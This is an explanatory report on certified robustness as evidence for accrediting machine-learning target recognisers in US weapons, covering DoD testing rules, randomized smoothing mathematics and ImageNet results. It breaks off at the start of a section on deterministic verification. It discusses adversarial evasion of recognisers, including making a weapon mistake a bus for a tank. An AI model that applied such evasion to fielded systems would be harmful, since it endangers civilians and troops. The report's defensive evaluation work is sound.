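# Certified robustness bounds as adversarial evidence in weapons accreditation

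## What weapons accreditation asks and what a robustness certificate is

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output cannot change as long as its input stays within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers began to develop such proofs after they found that a carefully chosen change to a picture, too small for a person to notice, can turn an image classifier's right answer into a wrong one. A weapon that uses machine learning to find or identify targets can have the same weakness, and a developer seeking permission to field it can offer certificates as evidence that an enemy will not be able to exploit that weakness. In the Pentagon's strict usage, accreditation means the official acceptance of a model, a simulation or a body of data for a stated purpose. For a whole weapon, the word is used more loosely and also covers the safety certifications and other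 approvals required before fielding.

An accreditation authority may have to rule on a target recogniser, a neural network that receives an image from a drone's camera and returns a label such as "tank" or "truck". Suppose the developer reports that it labelled 3,000 fresh test images without an error. If images in the field come from the same source as the test images, this result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. That condition fails in war, because an opponent can change what the camera records by painting vehicles, hanging netting or printing patterns, and has every reason to look for images that the recogniser gets wrong, however rare they are. The authority needs to know whether the opponent can produce such images, and a score on test images is almost no help in determining this.

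### Who decides in the United States

No single American office is responsible for weapons accreditation. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.61 sets out the formal procedure of verifying that a model matches its specification, validating that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use, and then accrediting it for that use. Pentagon testers have traditionally applied this procedure to simulations. The DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which offers guidance to government test teams, extends it to machine-learning models and the data behind them.

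The extension is awkward. A tester can compare a simulation with the thing it represents, but a target recogniser is a function with millions of fitted parameters, and whether it is good enough depends on the inputs it receives. The Department warns in the guidebook that the two senses of "model" differ. It also expects retraining to cause difficulty, because someone has to judge each time whether the revised model needs validating again.

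A weapon also needs approvals from different authorities for safety, cybersecurity and software assurance, joint interoperability and, depending on the platform and mission, airworthiness or autonomy under DoD Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons need an additional senior review before formal development and before fielding, according to a Department of Defense account of the directive's January 2023 revision. The senior officials work from a file that others prepare. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, described a working group whose job is to "put the paper package together" for them (Breaking Defense, 2023). A robustness certificate for an autonomous weapon would naturally belong in this file.

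Officials can also waive requirements under the directive, and Congress has legislated on the subject. AGORA, a database of AI law, lists an enacted provision headed "Notification of waivers" in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### What the test rules contain on adversarial inputs

Section 4.6 of the Department of Defense's guidebook describes the features of machine learning most likely to complicate approvals, several of which bear directly on deception. Brittleness is sensitivity to small changes in input. Testers should measure it and find the "problematic regions of the input space". The guidebook defines robustness as a model's worst-case performance, as opposed to its average or peak. Vulnerability to adversarial actions covers both cyberattacks on the model and "environmental manipulation", which would include paint and netting. Reviews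 of autonomous weapons must consider such vulnerabilities when assessing the risk that the weapon engages something it should not, or that its operators lose effective control of it.

A table in the guidebook matches these features with the concern that each raises for each approval:

| Approval | Brittleness | Worst-case performance | Adversarial vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | reliability | reliability | governability |
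| Safety | predictability | worst-case behaviour | risk mitigation |
| Cybersecurity | – | worst-case behaviour | adversarial inputs |
| Joint interoperability | – | emergent behaviour | – |
| Directive 3000.09 | unintended engagements | unintended engagements, loss of control | loss of control |
| Airworthiness | predictability | worst-case behaviour | risk mitigation |
| Accreditation of data | – | root causes of failures | – |
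| Accreditation of models | reproducibility | worst-case behaviour | – |

The table's last cell, on the accreditation of models, doesn't mention adversarial vulnerability, but the accompanying text includes identifying "any vulnerability to adversarial inputs" in that procedure. The text is the better guide, because a tester who followed only the table would leave adversarial vulnerability to the cybersecurity and safety authorities.

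A second difficulty is that the Department wants testers to characterise the nature *and likelihood* of worst-case performance. A likelihood makes sense for sensor noise or bad weather, but mostly not for an input that an opponent selects, because its frequency depends on what the opponent knows and wants, which testing the model cannot reveal. Testers can instead try to establish whether a bad input exists within some set of changes, which is the form of question that a certificate settles. Even so, the Department sets no certified radius (the distance within which a proof holds) in section 4.6, its table or the glossary, and it regards formal proof methods for machine learning as largely a research area.

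Operational testing has a binding rule of its own. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force from December 9, 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI for now. Most target recognisers therefore fall within it. Adversarial inputs come up at three points, with different force:

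- Tests "will involve" science-based methods for measuring a model's performance, and the examples given are accuracy, precision, recall and robustness against adversarial inputs.
- Evaluation of the model on its own "may include" its performance in the presence of adversarial attacks.
- Live-fire testing, which concerns survivability and lethality, "must" include evasion, along with data poisoning and other techniques against AI.

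Evasion is the heading that matters most for a target recogniser. The manual's glossary defines it as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that it produces inaccurate results or fails in its function. But the procedures do not specify how strong the attack should be, how long testers should keep trying, what share of attacks the system must withstand, or what certified radius it must achieve. Under these two documents, a certificate is neither required nor enough on its own to satisfy an authority.

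Each programme's test strategy has to state model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and how testers will derive additional ones suited to the system and its mission. A programme office could still include a certified measure among these metrics. The manual also directs test organisations to work with programme managers on contracts that give testers access to the model's architecture and trained parameters. Without that access, the government could not check a proof computed from the network's weights and would have to rely on the developer's claim.

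### The rules since June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had last been revised in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Press searches up to early December found no report of a new text, so the update is either late or was released without much notice. A developer preparing a submission would have to check the directive's official page.

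Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to object to the pace. By his account, the 2023 directive's procedures ensure that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation", and he asked how the Pentagon would keep that protection while it hurried systems into the field. He also warned that a foreign power might trick an American weapon into hitting friendly troops or a host country's civilians, because the United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights there. Discussions of camouflage tend to miss this threat. Such an opponent would want the weapon to mistake a bus for a tank, and a test programme that checks only whether targets can be hidden would not look for that failure.

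Manual 5000.101 may change too. Once the new guidance is out, the White House memorandum requires the Pentagon to bring all relevant policies into line with that guidance, so developers should also check whether the December 2024 edition is still current. The memorandum also gave the Director of the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standardised methods for testing and verifying AI in national security. Officials will publish these methods only "where appropriate", so an authority might apply a standard for adversarial testing that outside researchers cannot read.

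The institutions are changing along with the rules. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, must approve any departure from it by programmes under its oversight. The office lost staff in cuts in 2025, and it is unclear how closely it can still examine AI test plans. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Planners aim for the command to have an initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing. A Senate bill would give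 a new robotics command its own operational test authority.

A robustness certificate is specialised mathematical evidence that someone in government has to be able to read, and expertise is thin for now. In October the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

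### What a certificate proves

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an opponent chooses in order to make the model's output wrong. If $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $\delta$ is the change, the model receives $x' = x + \delta$. The threat model is the set of changes that the opponent is assumed able to make. For example, the opponent might be able to alter any pixel slightly, or to cover a tenth of the image with anything. Every claim of robustness is relative to some threat model, even if the claim doesn't state it.

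Most certificates describe the threat model by a distance between images, and two distances dominate. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single pixel difference:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

For example, an image might have four grey pixels with values 50, 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Brightening every pixel by 4 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 4 and an ℓ2 distance of $\sqrt{16+16+16+16} = 8$. Brightening only the first pixel, by 8, gives the same ℓ2 distance but an ℓ∞ distance of 8. An opponent limited to an ℓ2 distance of 8 can make either change, while one limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 4 can make only the uniform brightening. Published work usually rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so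 4 levels out of 255 become about 0.016.

The gap between the two measures grows with the number of pixel values $d$, because a change of ℓ∞ size $\epsilon$ can have an ℓ2 size as large as $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is 2 for four pixel values and 100 for 10,000. With 10,000 values, a proof that covers every change up to an ℓ2 distance of 8 grey levels covers a uniform brightening of only 0.08 of a grey level. A radius therefore means little unless the distance measure and pixel scale are also given.

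A certificate for a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le r,$$

where $r$ is the certified radius. Some methods compute it from the network's weights and prove it outright; others draw random samples and prove it at a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. In both cases $r$ is a lower bound. The nearest image that changes the label may lie well beyond it, so a small radius can reflect a fragile model or merely a weak proof.

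The formula does not depend on the correct label. If the recogniser labels a bus as a tank, a certificate at that image establishes that the mistake will survive every small change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose that a recogniser labels 820 of 1,000 test images correctly, and that 610 of those have a certified radius of 0.5 or more. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 61 per cent.

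"Robustness" thus has a much narrower meaning in a certificate than in the government documents. The Department of Defense defines it in the guidebook's glossary as the avoidance of unacceptably poor performance "regardless of inputs or mission context". The White House memorandum defines it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A certificate covers only a ball of stated size around one image. If a developer writes "certified robust" in a submission, an official with either government definition in mind will read it as a broader claim than the certificate supports.

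### Why attack testing cannot settle the question

The evasion tests in Manual 5000.101 are a form of attack testing, in which people run actual attacks on the model and record how often they fool it. A successful attack is conclusive because it produces an input that breaks the system, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret.

Testers can try every possible change only on toy examples. In the four-pixel image, an opponent who can move each pixel by up to 4 levels has 9 choices per pixel and 6,561 possible images, which a laptop could check in moments. For a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the same allowance gives $9^{784}$ images, a number with 749 digits. Testers therefore search, typically by calculating how the model's output responds to each pixel, shifting the pixels in the direction that worsens the output most, and repeating. The search can miss a fooling image because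 it starts from the wrong place, runs out of time, or stalls where the output barely responds to small changes. In each case, the test report looks the same as it would for a model that no permitted change can fool.

An opponent, meanwhile, is not limited to the testers' methods or deadline. One who captures a seeker has months to search for attacks, perhaps with techniques that nobody had published when the weapon went through its trials.

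For a given threat model and set of test images, attack testing and certification both put bounds on a model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, apart from the small stated chance of error in proofs that rely on sampling. In the example above, suppose that testers using changes of ℓ2 size up to 0.5 fool the recogniser on 100 of the 820 images that it normally gets right. Accuracy under attack is then 72 per cent. Certified accuracy is 61 per cent, so the robust accuracy lies between the two. The gap consists of 110 images for which the testers have found no successful attack and the developer has no proof of robustness. An authority that has only the attack result knows that the robust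 accuracy is at most 72 per cent, but has no lower bound for it.

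## How randomized smoothing produces a certified radius

Randomized smoothing gives a developer the lower bound that attack testing cannot. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority vote. If an opponent changes the image slightly, the noisy copies also change only slightly, so only a limited share of the votes can shift. The larger the majority, the more the opponent must change the image to overturn it.

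Earlier researchers had proved that such a vote resists small changes, but their guarantees were looser than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. Most researchers still use its procedure.

### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

The original network $f$ is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to return once Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has hit every pixel value independently:

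$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The developer chooses $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise. Every radius below is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically shifts a pixel by about half the range from black to white.

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label under this noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that $g$ returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

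$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the target recogniser labels 90 per cent of noisy copies "tank" and 5 per cent "truck", the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.64)$, or about 0.73.

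Most researchers use a shorter form. They assume that every vote not cast for the winner went to a single rival, so that $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

In the example this is 0.64. The short form is always safe, since no runner-up can have more than all the remaining votes, but it understates the radius when those votes are split among several classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the short form certifies no radius when $p_A$ is at or below one half, whereas the full form still can. With 40 per cent of votes for "tank", 20 per cent for the runner-up and $\sigma = 0.5$, the full form gives a radius of about 0.15.

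Neither formula includes the network's design or weights, so a government evaluator could check a certificate by running the network on noisy images, without access to its parameters. The formulas also omit the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is less of a handicap for large images than it might seem, because a high-resolution picture stays recognisable under stronger noise and so permits a larger $\sigma$.

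### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose an opponent changes the image from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and the noisy copies of the changed image form a cloud of the same shape centred on $x + \delta$. The evaluator knows only that $f$ returns "tank" on 90 per cent of the original cloud. To guarantee the label, the evaluator has to find the lowest share of "tank" that any $f$ consistent with this figure could return on the shifted cloud.

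Cohen and colleagues answer this by constructing the worst possible $f$. Any noisy image $z$ could come from either cloud, and the ratio of its probability density in the shifted cloud to its density in the original one is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The only part of this that varies with $z$ is $\delta \cdot (z - x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the opponent's change. The worst $f$ must still label 90 per cent of the original cloud "tank". It does the most damage when that 90 per cent has the least weight in the shifted cloud, which means the points furthest back, against the direction of $\delta$. So the worst $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ that divides the space into two half-spaces, with "tank" on the near side and another label on the far side. The argument follows the Neyman-Pearson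 lemma from statistics, which finds the best test between two hypotheses by ranking observations on the same kind of ratio.

With a flat boundary, only distances along $\delta$ matter. The boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations ahead of the original cloud's centre, and the opponent's change brings the centre closer to it by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations. The share of "tank" votes can therefore fall no lower than

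$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves at least 75 per cent of the votes for "tank", and a change of 0.5 leaves at least 61 per cent. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to one half. The short form of the theorem comes from requiring this share to stay above one half.

The same reasoning limits how fast a rival label's probability can rise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates both bounds. If a label's probability starts at $p$, then at distance $r$ it is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ and at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$. The winner's lower bound meets the runner-up's upper bound where $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma = \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma$, and solving for $r$ gives the full form of the certified radius.

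The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical ℓ2 size of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius in the example. But only the noise's spread along the direction of $\delta$ limits the opponent, and that spread is 0.5.

The vote shares alone cannot prove a larger radius. For any change to the input longer than the certified radius, there is a half-space classifier with the same vote shares whose label flips. A real network is seldom that vulnerable, but proving a larger radius for it would take knowledge of its inner workings, which smoothing does not use.

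### From votes to a radius

For a neural network, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, and their certification algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on a small set of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run it on a fresh and much larger set, usually 100,000, and count the copies that receive this label.
3. Convert the count into a lower limit on $p_A$ by the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the value of $p_A$ at which so high a count would occur with probability only $\alpha$.
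4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}$ of the limit. Otherwise abstain, meaning return no label.

The algorithm needs separate sets of votes to choose the label and to measure its strength, because using the same votes for both would slightly overstate that strength. Researchers usually set $\alpha$ to 0.001, so the chance of returning too large a radius for a given image is at most 0.1 per cent. These chances add up over many images, as covered in the discussion of sampling assumptions.

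Suppose the recogniser labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "tank". The lower limit on $p_A$ is about 0.897, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 that an exact $p_A$ of 0.9 would give. If it labelled only 50,300 copies "tank", the lower limit would be about 0.498, and the algorithm would abstain even though "tank" was the most common label.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. In the best possible case, all $n$ copies receive the same label. If the true probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^n$, so the lower limit is the $p$ for which $p^n = \alpha$:

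$$\underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$$

Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81$, no certified radius can exceed about $3.81\sigma$, which is 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. This limit applies even to a network that returns "tank" for every image and so cannot be fooled. Using a million copies raises the ceiling only to about $4.35\sigma$, while using 10,000, a common choice in recent papers, lowers it to about $3.20\sigma$. Any radius in a submission that is above the ceiling for the stated $\sigma$, $n$ and $\alpha$ is an error, and an official can check for this with a calculator and a table of the normal distribution.

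Abstention also matters once the weapon is in use, when it needs a label more than a radius. For this stage, Cohen and colleagues give a prediction algorithm that takes fewer votes than certification. It returns the label with the most votes if the lead is statistically clear, and abstains otherwise. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, it either returns the smoothed classifier's true label or abstains. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 votes, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

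That abstention rate was for ordinary photographs, and an opponent can raise it. A change just inside the certified radius can leave "tank" with slightly more than half the votes, too narrow a lead for a small sample to detect. The theorem still holds, because the smoothed classifier's true label is still "tank", but the weapon gets no answer. If it holds fire when the classifier abstains, this protects a bus that an enemy has tried to disguise as a tank, but it also lets a real enemy tank escape. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying the distance within which the leading label keeps a stated margin. In the example, demanding a guaranteed share of 60 per cent instead of a bare majority cuts the radius from 0.64 to about 0.51. A developer who reports only the larger radius has not ruled out forced abstention.

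### Making an existing network usable under noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the network recognises noisy images. An ordinary network has never seen images this noisy, so its votes are spread across many classes. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy falls sharply on CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of small images in ten categories) and on ImageNet when the network has trained only on clean images. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on noisy images from the start. A programme that has already bought and tested a recogniser may not want to retrain it.

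Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, places a denoising network in front of the recogniser. The software adds noise to a copy of the image, the denoiser removes as much of the noise as it can, and the recogniser labels the result. The original theorem covers any function from noisy images to labels, so it also covers the denoiser and recogniser combined. The resulting certificate applies to the two networks together.

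Nicholas Carlini and colleagues went further in 2022 by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model generates pictures from noise by predicting the noise in an image and removing it, usually over many steps. Their method, diffusion-denoised smoothing, picks the step whose usual noise level matches $\sigma$, rescales the noisy copy to suit that step, and has the model estimate all the noise at once. Subtracting this estimate gives a cleaned image for the recogniser. Both networks can be off-the-shelf models, and using one step instead of many saves time and avoids a build-up of errors.

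Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the cleaned image equals the original plus a multiple of the denoiser's error in estimating the noise, and that the multiple grows with $\sigma$. The recogniser therefore works on images slightly unlike those it trained on. To correct for this, they search for noise on which the denoiser's errors mislead the recogniser most, then fine-tune the recogniser on those cases. On ImageNet at radius 1, this raised certified accuracy from 54 per cent with an unmodified recogniser to 64 per cent. Fine-tuning on randomly drawn noise reached 59 per cent. A developer can therefore certify an existing recogniser without modifying it, but at a considerable loss of certified accuracy.

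*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tries to improve the denoising by guiding it over several steps. It gains two percentage points over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0, but the advantage shrinks at larger radii, where a military user would most want an improvement.

### Choosing the noise level

Stronger noise raises $R$ for any given vote share, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers the share. Which effect is larger depends on the image. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) works out the net effect for decision regions (the sets of images that receive a given label) with simple shapes. As $\sigma$ grows, the certified radius first increases, then shrinks, and reaches zero when the noise pushes most copies out of the region. This happens at a smaller $\sigma$ for narrower regions. A recogniser under heavy noise may therefore stop returning some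 labels altogether while still performing well on others.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports figures for the trade-off on ImageNet, using a current diffusion denoiser and 10,000 copies per image. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at each radius. Accuracy at radius 0 is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining. The first two rows use a recogniser without fine-tuning, and the last two adapt the noise level to each image.

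| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale (earlier adaptive method) | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The entry at radius 2 in the first row is zero because the sampling ceiling is about 1.6 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 copies. Increasing $\sigma$ to 1.0 raises the ceiling to 3.2 but lowers ordinary accuracy by 18 percentage points. A programme office has to choose between these settings before fielding, based on how large a change it thinks the enemy is likely to make.

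### Noise that varies from image to image

Using strong noise on images that tolerate it and weak noise on the rest could avoid the trade-off, but doing this naively breaks the proof. The half-space argument compares two clouds of the same width. If the system chooses $\sigma$ by inspecting the image, an opponent's change to the image could alter $\sigma$, and therefore the width of the second cloud.

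Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate holds as long as $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region, even if it varies elsewhere. Their system certifies that constancy with an additional round of smoothing. A small network classifies noisy copies of the image, and a majority vote selects the best noise level from a short list. This vote has its own certified radius. The recogniser then classifies copies with the chosen noise, and a second vote selects the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii. Each round receives half of $\alpha$, so the total chance of error stays the same. The researchers also formalised their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. This should interest an authority that is short of specialists.

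The practical gain from dual smoothing is modest. The paper reports improvements in certified accuracy on ImageNet of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but these are relative gains over Multiscale, the earlier adaptive method. At radius 1.0, the rise from 41.0 to 48.0 per cent is 7 percentage points. A fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 does better than either adaptive method at all three radii, even without fine-tuning. Dual smoothing's advantage over that fixed setting is some certified accuracy at radius 2, where the fixed setting has none, but it takes about 60 per cent more computation to run. A developer who knows roughly what size of change to defend against has little reason to use it.

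### Current results on ImageNet

The table below compares the highest certified accuracies from 2025 with the 2019 figures, which are now only of historical interest. All values are percentages, and a dash marks a radius with no reported value.

| Work | Test images | Copies per image | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 500 | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
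| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 100 | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The middle row comes from Lei, Berner and colleagues' *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025). They train a single network to produce the same internal representation for a clean image and for progressively noisier versions of it, then fine-tune it to assign labels, so there is no separate denoiser to run. They also report 25.0 per cent at radius 2.5.

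Hedayatnia and colleagues have the best figure at every radius in the table, but they measured it on only 100 images. A score of 74 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 64 to 82 per cent, so their lead over Lei and colleagues at radius 0.5 may be partly chance. The 2026 papers on smoothing discussed here aim mainly to reduce the computation needed for certification and don't replace these figures.

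Rows like these also overstate what a single classifier achieves, because researchers commonly train or test several, one for each $\sigma$, and report the best score at each radius. In the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, the scores up to radius 1.5 belong to a classifier with 79 per cent ordinary accuracy, and those from radius 2 upwards to another with 68 per cent. A weapon carrying one of these classifiers wouldn't achieve every score in the row. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 figures also combine several classifiers, with ordinary accuracy falling from 67 per cent for the one behind the first column to 44 per cent for the one behind the last.

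The recogniser behind the denoiser also matters. At radius 1, unmodified diffusion-denoised smoothing scores 52.4 per cent in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* but 41.4 per cent in a re-run by Lei and colleagues, who used a much smaller recogniser. An authority can't infer much about a military system from a published score for the same method, and should ask for certified accuracy on that system's own images at a single stated $\sigma$.

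### Why the average radius misleads

Many papers summarize a classifier's results in one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) make a strong case that researchers should stop using this metric.

The average certified radius favors easy images because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. With $\sigma = 1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.1. Raising $p_A$ from zero to 0.76 on a hard image adds about the same amount to the average, even though it turns a failure into a certified success. Improving a hard image adds nothing if $p_A$ stays below one half.

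Taken to the limit, this rewards a useless classifier. Sun and colleagues imagine a test set with two equally common labels and a classifier that returns the same label for every image. It is right half the time, and its votes are always unanimous. A rival has $p_A = 0.9$ on every image and is always right. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the two averages depend on the number of noisy copies:

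| Copies per image | Always the same label | Always right, 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice, and the useless classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. A recogniser that called everything a tank could score very well on a test set containing many tanks.

The researchers also found this effect in real training methods. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, every method they examined had raised its average certified radius by becoming more robust on easy images, but did worse on hard ones than plain training on noisy images. They then deliberately removed hard images from the training data, gave easy ones more weight, and achieved the best average yet on CIFAR-10. Of the 13 papers from major conferences that they reviewed, seven claimed the state of the art based on the average alone. The metric remains in use, and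 Hedayatnia and colleagues report it alongside certified accuracy.

The hard images for a target recogniser are likely to include half-hidden vehicles and unusual viewing angles, which an enemy will seek out. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of $p_A$ over the test images. Certified accuracy at stated radii, broken down by target type, is easier to read and would serve an accreditation authority almost as well.

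### The weapon has to field the smoothed classifier

Every guarantee in this section applies to $g$, the majority vote under noise. The base classifier $f$ has no certificate, and a tiny change to the image may still flip its label. If a developer certifies $g$ but installs $f$ alone to save time on a small onboard computer, the certificate does not cover the weapon. For each image it labels, the fielded software must make copies with added noise of the certified $\sigma$, pass them through the same denoiser and recogniser, and take the majority vote. This multiplies the computation per image, which creates a strong temptation to substitute something faster.

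One kind of substitute is a network that predicts the outcome of the vote. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a copy of the recogniser to estimate the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. They compare its estimates with real votes on a separate set of images to set a safety margin, which they subtract from later estimates. If the radius computed from the reduced share is positive, then, at a stated confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the image the same label as the substitute and keeps it throughout the radius. Otherwise, the method gives no guarantee for the substitute's label.

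A positive radius guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's label stays constant around the image. If an opponent moves the image within that radius, the substitute receives a new input, and the proof does not guarantee that it will return the same label. The weapon could check that the radius is positive for the image it actually receives, but the safety margin holds only for images from the same source as the calibration set, and an opponent's images come from a different source.

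Lin and colleagues replace the votes with a calculation. They approximate the recogniser by a linear function near the image, use it to estimate how the recogniser's outputs would vary under noise, and draw samples from the estimated distribution. On small computers such as a Raspberry Pi 4, this is up to 494 times faster. But the confidence limit then applies to the estimated distribution, so if the approximation overstates $p_A$, the radius can be too large however many samples the developer draws. A linear approximation is least reliable under the heavy noise that large radii require. An evaluator who receives such a certificate should ask for ordinary votes on a sample of the same images and check that the resulting confidence limits are no lower than the certificate's.

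## How deterministic verification proves that an output cannot change

Deterministic verification certifies the network itself, whereas randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote built around the network. A verifier is a program that uses the network's weights to compute whether any input in a stated region can change the output.

The task is a search for the worst input. A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest one. Suppose that a recogniser labels an image $x$ "tank" and that an opponent can move each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. In the formulation that De Palma (2026) uses in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the verifier looks for the smallest lead that "tank" can have over each rival label $j$ anywhere in the region:

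$$m_j = \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(F_{\text{tank}}(x') - F_j(x')\big)$$

If every $m_j$ is positive, no permitted change alters the label. If one is negative, the image that produces it is a successful attack.

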